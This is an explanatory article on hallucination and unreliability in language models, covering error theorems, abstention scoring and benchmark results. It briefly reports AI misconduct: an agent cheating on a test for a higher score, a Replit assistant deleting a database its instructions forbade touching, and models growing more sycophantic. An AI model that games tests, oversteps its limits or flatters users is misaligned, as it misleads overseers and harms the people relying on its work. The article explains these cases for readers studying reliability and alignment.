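# Hallucination and unreliability as a possible limit on the usefulness of language models

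## What does it mean to say that unreliability limits language models?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions and write software, and increasingly as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Their abilities are very uneven. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet models of the same generation still miss some easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models four versions of each question, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, could answer every set of four at least once, but its chance of getting a whole set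 right on all four tries at each version averaged only 92%.

Some forecasters see such failures as a reason to expect transformative AI later than others do. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive is called a timeline. Whether the failures justify longer timelines depends on what kind of failures they are and what causes them.

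### How a model comes to be wrong

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust a neural network's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next in a huge body of text. Nothing in that text marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the consequence with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled pictures, because the pictures contain a pattern, but no program can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. Spelling also follows patterns, and spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. A fact that appears once or twice in the training text, such as the title of an obscure dissertation, is more like the birthday. The model cannot work it out from anything else, though it can easily produce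 a plausible title.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. To make a reasoning model, they use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, to train the model to write out long chains of working before it answers. This later training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know the answer, but the scoring often favors guessing. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

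When someone asks a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two runs of the same question can therefore diverge as soon as two fragments are about equally likely. Each fragment depends on everything before it, so one bad draw early on can spoil the rest of the answer. Developers can set the software to always take the most likely fragment, but rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still make runs differ. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several sources of inconsistency. Consistent answers are not necessarily correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

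### The vocabulary of error

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Abstaining would have served the user better.

Counting only right answers hides this difference. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and its later gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But the older model answered 75% of the questions wrongly and abstained on 1%, while the later one answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The overall error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, fell by about two thirds. The conditional hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined,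 fell just as steeply, from 99% to 33%.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Such a model may still be wrong often, but its user has some idea which answers to check.

Reliability is how consistently a system does correctly what it is able to do, across repeated runs and small changes in the task. Researchers use two measures to distinguish ability from reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time. Over four independent attempts, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, and its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. An average score of 80% across many tasks doesn't show whether a model is inconsistent in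 this way, because a model that always succeeds at four fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest has the same average. Its pass^4 is also 80%. Users can learn which tasks to avoid giving this second model, but the first could fail at any task.

### Four faults under one name

People call a model unreliable for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. One is ignorance, when the model lacks a fact or skill that more training or a search tool may supply. Another is invention, when it fills a gap with something false. A model that abstains more will invent less, even if it learns nothing new. The third is inconsistency, when the model fails on some runs at a task it completes on others. Asking several times and comparing the answers can help with this. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the average shortfall came from questions that a model missed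 on every run and half from questions it missed only on some, so fixing inconsistency alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The argument about unreliability concerns ignorance, invention and inconsistency, not deliberate rule-breaking. An agent may be able to follow an instruction and still act against it, for instance by cheating on a test to get a higher score. That would be a problem even in a system that never made a mistake, and it belongs to the study of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims that people intend. Some incidents are hard to classify. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database although its instructions forbade it, and we cannot tell from the deletion alone whether the assistant lost track of the instruction or overrode it.

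### Counting in nines

Engineers often express reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in failures.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |

When accuracy is already high, further gains are nearly invisible on an ordinary chart. But for a firm that runs 10,000 tasks a day, going from 99.9% to 99.99% reduces failures from ten a day to one.

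The number of nines depends on the task as much as on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries at the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, which is about 1.7 nines. Models have scored far lower on realistic office work. *AI's Reliability Gap* reviewed ten recent tests of jobs such as bank customer support and tax work, and concluded that no model was close to a single nine. Newer versions have since replaced the latest models the essay covers, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

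### The argument, premise by premise

The case that unreliability should lengthen timelines rests on three premises:

1. Some of the error rates of language models resist scaling. They fall little, or not at all, as developers add computing power and data.
2. The work that would transform the economy needs very low error rates.
3. Nothing outside the model, such as a search tool, an automatic test or a human reviewer, makes up the difference at a bearable cost.

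If all three hold, a forecast based only on what models can do on a good run will put transformative AI too early.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for the first two premises. Writing in Fortune (2025), he pointed out that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 15 times the computing power of its predecessor and was still unreliable in the same way. A few months later, in The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), he dismissed the fear of mass office unemployment because there are "too many white-collar jobs where getting the right answer actually matters." Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) offers some support for the third premise. Developers now often have a model draw its answers from relevant documents, which has raised accuracy, but not to 100%.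 Workers who double-check the output can lose the time the tool saved them.

A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Let *e* be the share of tasks that a model gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that checking catches and repairs, and *t* the share of failures that the work can tolerate. The argument amounts to the claim that

*e*(1 − *c*) > *t*

for most of the work that matters, and that this will stay true for a long time. Suppose that a model fails on 2% of tasks and that checks repair nine in ten of the failures. Two failures per thousand remain. That is good enough for work that can bear ten per thousand and hopeless for work that can bear one in ten thousand. So it is possible to grant that models will go on making mistakes and still reject the conclusion, either because checking is good or because the work is forgiving. The inequality may also hold in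 one trade and fail in another. Software comes with automatic tests, and much legal or managerial work has nothing like them.

One reader of *AI's Reliability Gap* replied that people are unreliable too, and that software firms cope by reviewing and testing every programmer's work, which reduces errors to an acceptable level that is still far from zero. The reader suggested that different models could act as programmer, reviewer and tester, but thought that so much checking might currently cost more than it is worth.

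### A fixed limit or slow improvement

The premise about scaling has a strong and a weak reading, and people who hold one often get replies meant for the other. On the strong reading, error rates stop falling at a level too high for the work in question. On the weak reading, error rates keep falling, but too slowly for short timelines.

A model that fails on 2% of tasks must cut its failure rate twentyfold before it can do unchecked work that tolerates only one failure per thousand tasks. If the rate halves every three months, this will take about thirteen months. If it halves every year, it will take a little over four years. If it levels off at 1%, the model will never be reliable enough for that work, and developers will need a different kind of system.

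If unreliability is a fixed limit, performance should level off even as computing power keeps growing, and each new generation of models should make the same sorts of mistake. More spending on larger models would then be wasted. If reliability is instead improving slowly, known mistakes should disappear, but late, and forecasters should move their dates back by some number of years rather than drop them. Over a year or two the two patterns can look much alike, which is one reason the dispute has lasted.

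Губайловский reported in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) that two Stanford researchers collected 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers of late 2022 to late 2025 and tried the original prompts on twenty newer models. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, after about 16 months on average, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three flaws had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on how far errors in general can be reduced, though there may be limits for particular kinds of error. Developers may also have worked hardest to fix the quirks that were widely cited.

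### Who holds which view

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded the company AMI Labs, comes closest to treating unreliability as a fixed limit. In July 2026, he called language models useful but not a route to real intelligence, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul that October, he said this was because they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, as reported by Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. He is criticizing the models' design more than their rate of factual error, and his company is building an alternative. On the same visit, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, as reported by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

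Marcus now sounds closer to the view that language models are improving slowly. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) conceded that one can argue things are improving, but objected that they "may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested." That claim is about investors' returns, and investors can lose money on a technology that still transforms the economy.

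Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, tested the weak reading with Rabanser and colleagues. They measured 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They call this an industry-wide plateau, though two years of slow progress do not establish that progress will stop. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, argued in 2025 that each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. *AI's Reliability Gap* concludes that models will probably not displace most office workers in the foreseeable future, but concedes that nobody can show this with real confidence.

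Forecasters on the other side extrapolate from measured trends. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. On tests by the research organisation METR, the 50% time horizon rose from about two hours to about twelve in roughly a year, though a 50% success rate is still far below even 90%. OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter, reports that its newer models hallucinate less, and argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can always decline to answer.

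## Do mathematical proofs show that language models must hallucinate?

The case for longer timelines depends on error rates staying high as models are scaled up, and a mathematical proof would be the best evidence of that. Several papers since 2023 have titles that suggest they contain such a proof. Some of their theorems come from statistics and give an error rate, but only for models that imitate text faithfully. Others, from the theory of computation, apply to every possible program but don't give an error rate.

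### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a model would state falsehoods if its training text contained none. They considered only arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof assumes an ideal, unchanging world in which every document states at most one such fact and all the stated facts are true. It also assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones, since there are many more lunches a person did not eat than ones they did, and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true.

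The model must meet one condition, calibration, which here refers to how often it generates statements, not to the confidence it expresses. It is calibrated if, for any given probability, the statements it generates with that probability together make up the same share of its output as of real text.

Real text keeps introducing new facts, so a calibrated model has to assign some probability to facts it has never seen. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this probability from the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It works because an observation removed at random from the sample is new to the rest exactly when it occurred once.

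Suppose that the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and that 20% of them are about people whose birthday is stated nowhere else in the text, perhaps because it appeared only in an obituary. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It has no information about their birthdays, so each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and about 19.9% of the model's birthday statements are false.

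The theorem itself subtracts some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. For lunches the third term is negligible. For birthdays it isn't, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, and 300/364 is 0.82. At that level of certainty the inequality guarantees nothing about birthdays, though a later version of the theorem repairs this.

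Kalai and Vempala also proved that their lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much. A crude program that memorizes the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements at the right rate is almost perfectly calibrated, and it hallucinates no more often than the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

More data does not necessarily lower this floor. In many natural collections, a few items are very common and most are rare, and the share of items that appear only once often stays about the same as the collection grows. This is the strongest support the theorems give to the idea of a fixed limit. But Kalai and Vempala warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because developers can train a model further after pretraining and give up some calibration to reduce falsehoods.

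Kalai and Vempala also noticed that their theorem did not explain the most notorious hallucinations of the time, invented references, because scholars advertise their work and the title of a book or article usually appears in many places. They suspected that the models lacked the capacity to store so many titles, and thought that other designs or training methods might fix the problem. That view has held up well. In the Stanford test of old prompts, the newest models almost never invented references.

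### Generating is harder than judging

OpenAI's full paper of September 2025, by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang, extends the result to errors of every kind and to models that can say "I don't know." It rests on the observation that any language model can double as a judge of statements. Imagine a test on which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Let *V* be the number of possible valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors. The model counts an item as valid if it would generate that item with a probability above 1/*E*. The theorem is that

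generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that lie above the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Suppose first that the model misclassifies an error as a valid statement. Half the test is split equally among the *E* errors, so each has a weight of 1/(2*E*). But the model generates this one with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice its weight in the test.

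Now suppose that the model wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of real text and hence 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output also lies below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only *V* valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/*E*. Nearly all of the 10% must therefore be errors, which is again twice the error rate on the test. The two correction terms account for the small share that is valid and for any mismatch between the model's output and real text.

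It follows that a model that can only toss a coin when it judges some class of statements will get nearly all of them wrong when it generates them, provided that there are many ways to be wrong. For arbitrary facts, the paper derives a sharper bound from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the data. With *N* examples and *E* possible wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

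singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For the 100 million birthdays, this is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generates the statements above the threshold too rarely, scaling up all their probabilities together would fit the training text better, so a model that still has a large δ has not finished learning. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

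A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because real text is full of answers and a model that never gives any is badly calibrated. Its δ is so large that the bound drops to zero. A base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, cannot avoid errors this way, because pretraining rewards it for resembling the text. Adding abstentions to the training text would do little to help, because a calibrated model would abstain only as often as the text does and guess the rest of the time.

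The OpenAI researchers concluded that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They pointed out that anyone could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers to build a system that never hallucinates, if it said "I don't know" to any question those two couldn't answer.

The same inequality also covers errors that better models avoid. Language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the two before it. After "was completely out of," such a model can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind," so it must be wrong at least half the time when both are equally common. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" on each of ten tries. It processes words in fragments of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and found the single D.

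### Why guessing survives later training

The OpenAI researchers argue that models still guess, instead of learning to abstain through further training, because the scoring of tests favors guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, which uses real conversations, may score "I don't know" below an answer with minor falsehoods. Developers use such scores to choose among training methods, so they choose methods that encourage guessing.

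The proposed remedy is an old one from school exams. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold that the question states openly. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points if it answers. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. One that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain. Ordinary grading is the case *t* = 0, where even a wild guess has a positive expected score.

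Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models of 2025 using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the method raised the scores of all four models. This held even when the stated penalty was zero, though the model then picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

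The experiment also exposed a weakness in the argument. When the instructions set the penalty for a wrong answer at 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the two-answer method, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right, and these models overestimated their chances. Better grading gives developers a reason to fix this overconfidence, but not a method. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

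*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that tests reward guessing, but argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination and that bad grading only adds to it. Such a guarantee would have to hold for models after all their training. The two statistical bounds do not, because later training can break the calibration they rely on.

### A question that every program gets wrong

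Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a theorem that does cover fully trained models. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any text as input and always finishes with some output. They define the ground truth as a function that gives the single correct output for every input. They say a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, it still differs from the ground truth on at least one input. This definition is much broader than the usual one, since any mistake counts.

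The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Write the models in a list, with a separate entry for every stage of a model's training, and write all possible questions in another. Then fill in a table with each model's answers. Here is a corner of such a table, with numbers for answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
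|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 2 | **9** | 5 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 3 | **6** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 7 |

Each correct answer, shown in the last row, is one more than the diagonal number in its column. Model 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so no model matches the last row everywhere, however long the list is. If the rule is changed so that the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model makes infinitely many errors. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on question 3 and every later question.

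One such list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. According to Xu and colleagues, that covers all existing language models. They also proved that any single computable model, whatever its speed, will hallucinate for some ground truth. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that assign probabilities to answers. Each model on a list assigns more than a set probability to wrong answers on at least one input.

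A model can escape this theorem by never answering, but if it answers even one question from outside its training data, a mathematician can define a ground truth that makes that answer wrong. Xu and colleagues concluded from this that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as databases or human control.

The conclusion that language models must hallucinate is much stronger than the theorem. The mathematician chooses the ground truth after seeing the models' answers, in order to make them wrong, but the facts people ask about do not depend on what the models say. A pocket calculator is also a computable system, so by the same argument there are functions it gets wrong, but this does not imply that it will fail at multiplication.

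Xu and colleagues give some natural examples of impossible tasks. One is to list every string of a given length, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length. Another is to decide in general whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do. But ordinary software fails at these tasks too. Xu and colleagues also concede that their theorem does not explain errors on problems a model is capable of solving, such as counting the Ds in a word, and that it does not apply when a model can draw on outside knowledge about the ground truth.

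### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The diagonal argument does not show how often a user would meet an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first proved a slightly stronger form of the negative theorem: there is a single ground truth on which every language model errs infinitely often. They then proved that, under the same definitions, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

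The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will see a wrong answer less than once in a million questions.

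The positive theorem requires enough good training data, a suitable learning method, and some advance knowledge of how long users' inputs tend to be. Only finitely many texts are shorter than any given length, and users rarely enter very long ones, so enough data can in principle cover almost everything that people will ask. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

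But "enough" data may be an absurd amount. The theorem doesn't assume that the truth follows patterns, so in the worst case the data must cover most of the questions themselves. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters. Suzuki and colleagues have shown that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people see, but not that developers can eliminate them. The singleton rate gives a better idea of how far real data falls short, since it estimates how much of what comes next will be new.

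### Theorems from 2026

Most of the theory published in 2026 is about what a model gives up when it avoids error. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid every hallucination by abstaining on every input, so it focuses on how large a class of inputs a system can answer correctly without ever stating a falsehood. The paper uses known theorems of computability to make this question precise and does not claim any new ones.

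*Innovation* (2026) proves that a model that goes beyond the statements in its training data will state falsehoods at a rate proportional to how often it does so, even when the training text is very large. Kalai and Vempala's strongest result assumes that all unseen statements have, on average, the same probability of appearing in real text. Without that assumption, they have only a weaker bound, which no longer rules out a hallucination rate of zero once the training text is large enough. The proof in *Innovation* does not need that assumption, but it still assumes that true statements are scarce among the unseen ones and that nothing in the data marks them out. The second condition fails for arithmetic and for any other subject with rules that a model can learn.

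Another line of work studies a learner that sees example after example from an unknown language, meaning any set of strings, and must produce new, correct examples. Earlier theorems, which the OpenAI researchers discuss, show that for many families of languages a learner must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers learners that may keep making errors forever, as long as the error rate is limited. For some families, no algorithm can keep the rate below any fixed level short of 100%. This worst-case result shows that such families exist, but it gives no reason to think that English or Python presents the same difficulty.

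*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) presents hallucination as a result of using memory as efficiently as possible. This explanation is closer to that of Kalai and Vempala, who suspected that models invent references because their capacity is limited, and developers can buy more capacity.

### From a bound to a limit on usefulness

Of these theorems, only the bounds based on the singleton rate give a figure that could be compared with the error rate acceptable in a particular job. That figure applies to a base model recalling arbitrary facts from memory, but the assistants people use have all had further training. No theorem gives a minimum error rate for such an assistant in law, programming or research.

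The bounds do establish that a model cannot reliably supply facts that its data does not contain. If it learns to abstain perfectly, the 20% of birthdays in the example become gaps instead of falsehoods. The user still lacks those dates but no longer has to doubt the other 80%. Some gaps will never be filled because, as Kalai and colleagues note, some questions have no available answer, even for a human expert. A gap also does much less harm than a falsehood when someone can look the fact up, and much more when nobody can.

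The theorems are even less relevant to inconsistency. They concern what a model cannot know or compute, but a model that completes a task on one run can do that task. Mathematical impossibility therefore does not explain why GPT-6.2 Astra missed easy questions that it had answered correctly on other tries.

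## Do newer models, and reasoning models in particular, invent more facts?

Since the theorems leave the matter open, only tests can show how often assistants invent facts and whether newer ones do so less. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the technical document that accompanied the new reasoning models o3 and the smaller o4-mini, reported results that seemed to show the problem getting worse. On questions about people, o3 gave false answers twice as often as o1, an earlier reasoning model, and o4-mini gave them three times as often as o1.

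### The o3 and o4-mini results

OpenAI ran two tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA, and reported how often a model was right and how often it hallucinated on each. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. The two figures for a test never add up to more than 100%, so both appear to be shares of all questions, and the remaining questions should mostly be ones the model declined to answer.

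| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On both tests, o3 got more questions right than o1, but it also abstained far less. On PersonQA, it answered 29 more questions in every hundred, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it hardly ever abstained, and gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred questions.

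Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found the PersonQA increase interesting but was not sure it deserved dozens of headlines. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test, so outsiders could not examine the questions or the grading.

OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones. That fits the table but doesn't explain why o3 makes more claims. A model may make more claims because it knows more or because it guesses more often. Since the extra answers were wrong more often than right, guessing must have played a large part.

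OpenAI pointed to o4-mini's small size as an explanation for its performance, since smaller models store fewer facts. That would explain why o4-mini got only 20 of every 100 SimpleQA questions right, but not why it answered 99 of them, because a model that knows few facts can still abstain.

Reinforcement learning may also have contributed. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose final answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. This training can also reward guessing, and it doesn't penalize an invented step in the working as long as the final answer is correct. A model could learn to guess and invent steps, then do the same when answering questions about people. But o1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so this kind of training cannot by itself explain the difference between o1 and o3. If training was responsible, OpenAI must have changed how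 much or what kind it used, and outsiders cannot see what changed.

The episode therefore involved no comparison between reasoning models and ordinary ones, although many people took it as evidence against reasoning models in general. OpenAI's next small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, provides better evidence. In OpenAI's September 2025 comparison, it abstained on about half of SimpleQA and gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini. Whatever caused o4-mini's frequent guessing, developers could remove most of it through training within a few months.

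### Two hallucination rates

The hallucination rates in the system card are overall error rates. Many later reports give the conditional hallucination rate instead, which leaves out the questions the model got right. The two are related by

overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate.

The two rates can rank the same models differently. On PersonQA, o3 gave no correct answer to 41% of the questions and a wrong answer to 33%, so its conditional rate was 33/41, or 80%. For o4-mini it was 48/64, or 75%. O3 looks slightly worse by the conditional rate, but it gave 33 false answers per hundred questions, while o4-mini gave 48.

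The conditional rate can rise even when a model improves. If a model gets 50 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40, its conditional rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it did not get right. If its developers then teach it the answers to the 40 questions it skipped, it will get 90 right and 10 wrong. Its conditional rate will then be 100%, even though it makes the same 10 errors as before.

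The conditional rate is still useful because it shows how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't have the right one. The overall error rate also depends on how many facts the model has learned and how hard the questions are. Someone who already has an answer from the model needs a different figure, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. On PersonQA, that share was 25% for o1, 36% for o3 and 57% for o4-mini.

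### AA-Omniscience

Most published comparisons of current models use a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance and price of AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. According to the paper, a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

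The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions score zero. This is equivalent to the exam rule that OpenAI's researchers proposed with a wrong answer losing one point, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. Artificial Analysis (2025) penalizes guesses here and not everywhere because an attempt at new software is often useful even if it might not work, whereas nobody benefits from an invented fact.

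In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly than the others. The questions are deliberately difficult, so these proportions are a poor guide to everyday use.

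By September 2026 the best scores on the same version of the test had passed 40. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a conditional hallucination rate of 15% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 63% accuracy and a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The formula above gives overall error rates of about 7.5% for Argon and 19% for Astra. Argon's index was 42 and Astra's 43, but a reader who saw only the conditional rates or only the accuracy figures would think one model far better than the other.

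Conditional rates alone are least informative for weak models. On one edition of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if it answers few correctly.

### The newest results

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

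Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* give enough figures to work out full results for four leading models. The overall error rates, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's conditional rate can be calculated from the published accuracy, index and conditional rate figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong (overall error rate) | Conditional rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Index |
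|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same index, but Fable 5.1 answers 20 more questions in every hundred correctly and 20 more wrongly. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a false answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 points and Argon scores 48. With a penalty of nine points, as in an exam where candidates are told to answer only when they are 90% sure, Argon scores 30 and Fable 5.1 scores −130. A writer looking for leads may prefer Fable 5.1, but a pharmacist who has no time to look anything up should prefer Argon.

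News reports have confused these numbers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a rate of 4.2% for Carbon and called it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon's conditional rate as 11% and Argon's as the lowest, at 4%, so Voss most likely attributed Argon's figure to Carbon. Carbon's overall error rate is between 4.4% and 4.9%, allowing for rounding, so 4.2% is close to correct as a share of all questions. Under either reading, the figure does not mean that 4.2% of what Carbon tells its users is false.

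Removing easy questions should lower scores, and most models' scores did fall, but Argon's index rose from 42 to 46 between versions. Its conditional rate dropped from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. A likely reason is that many of Argon's apparent errors on the old version came from faulty questions or wrong answer keys. These faults can account for much of the error rate of a model that answers only when it is fairly sure, because it makes few real mistakes, but they have little effect on the rate of a model that guesses half the time.

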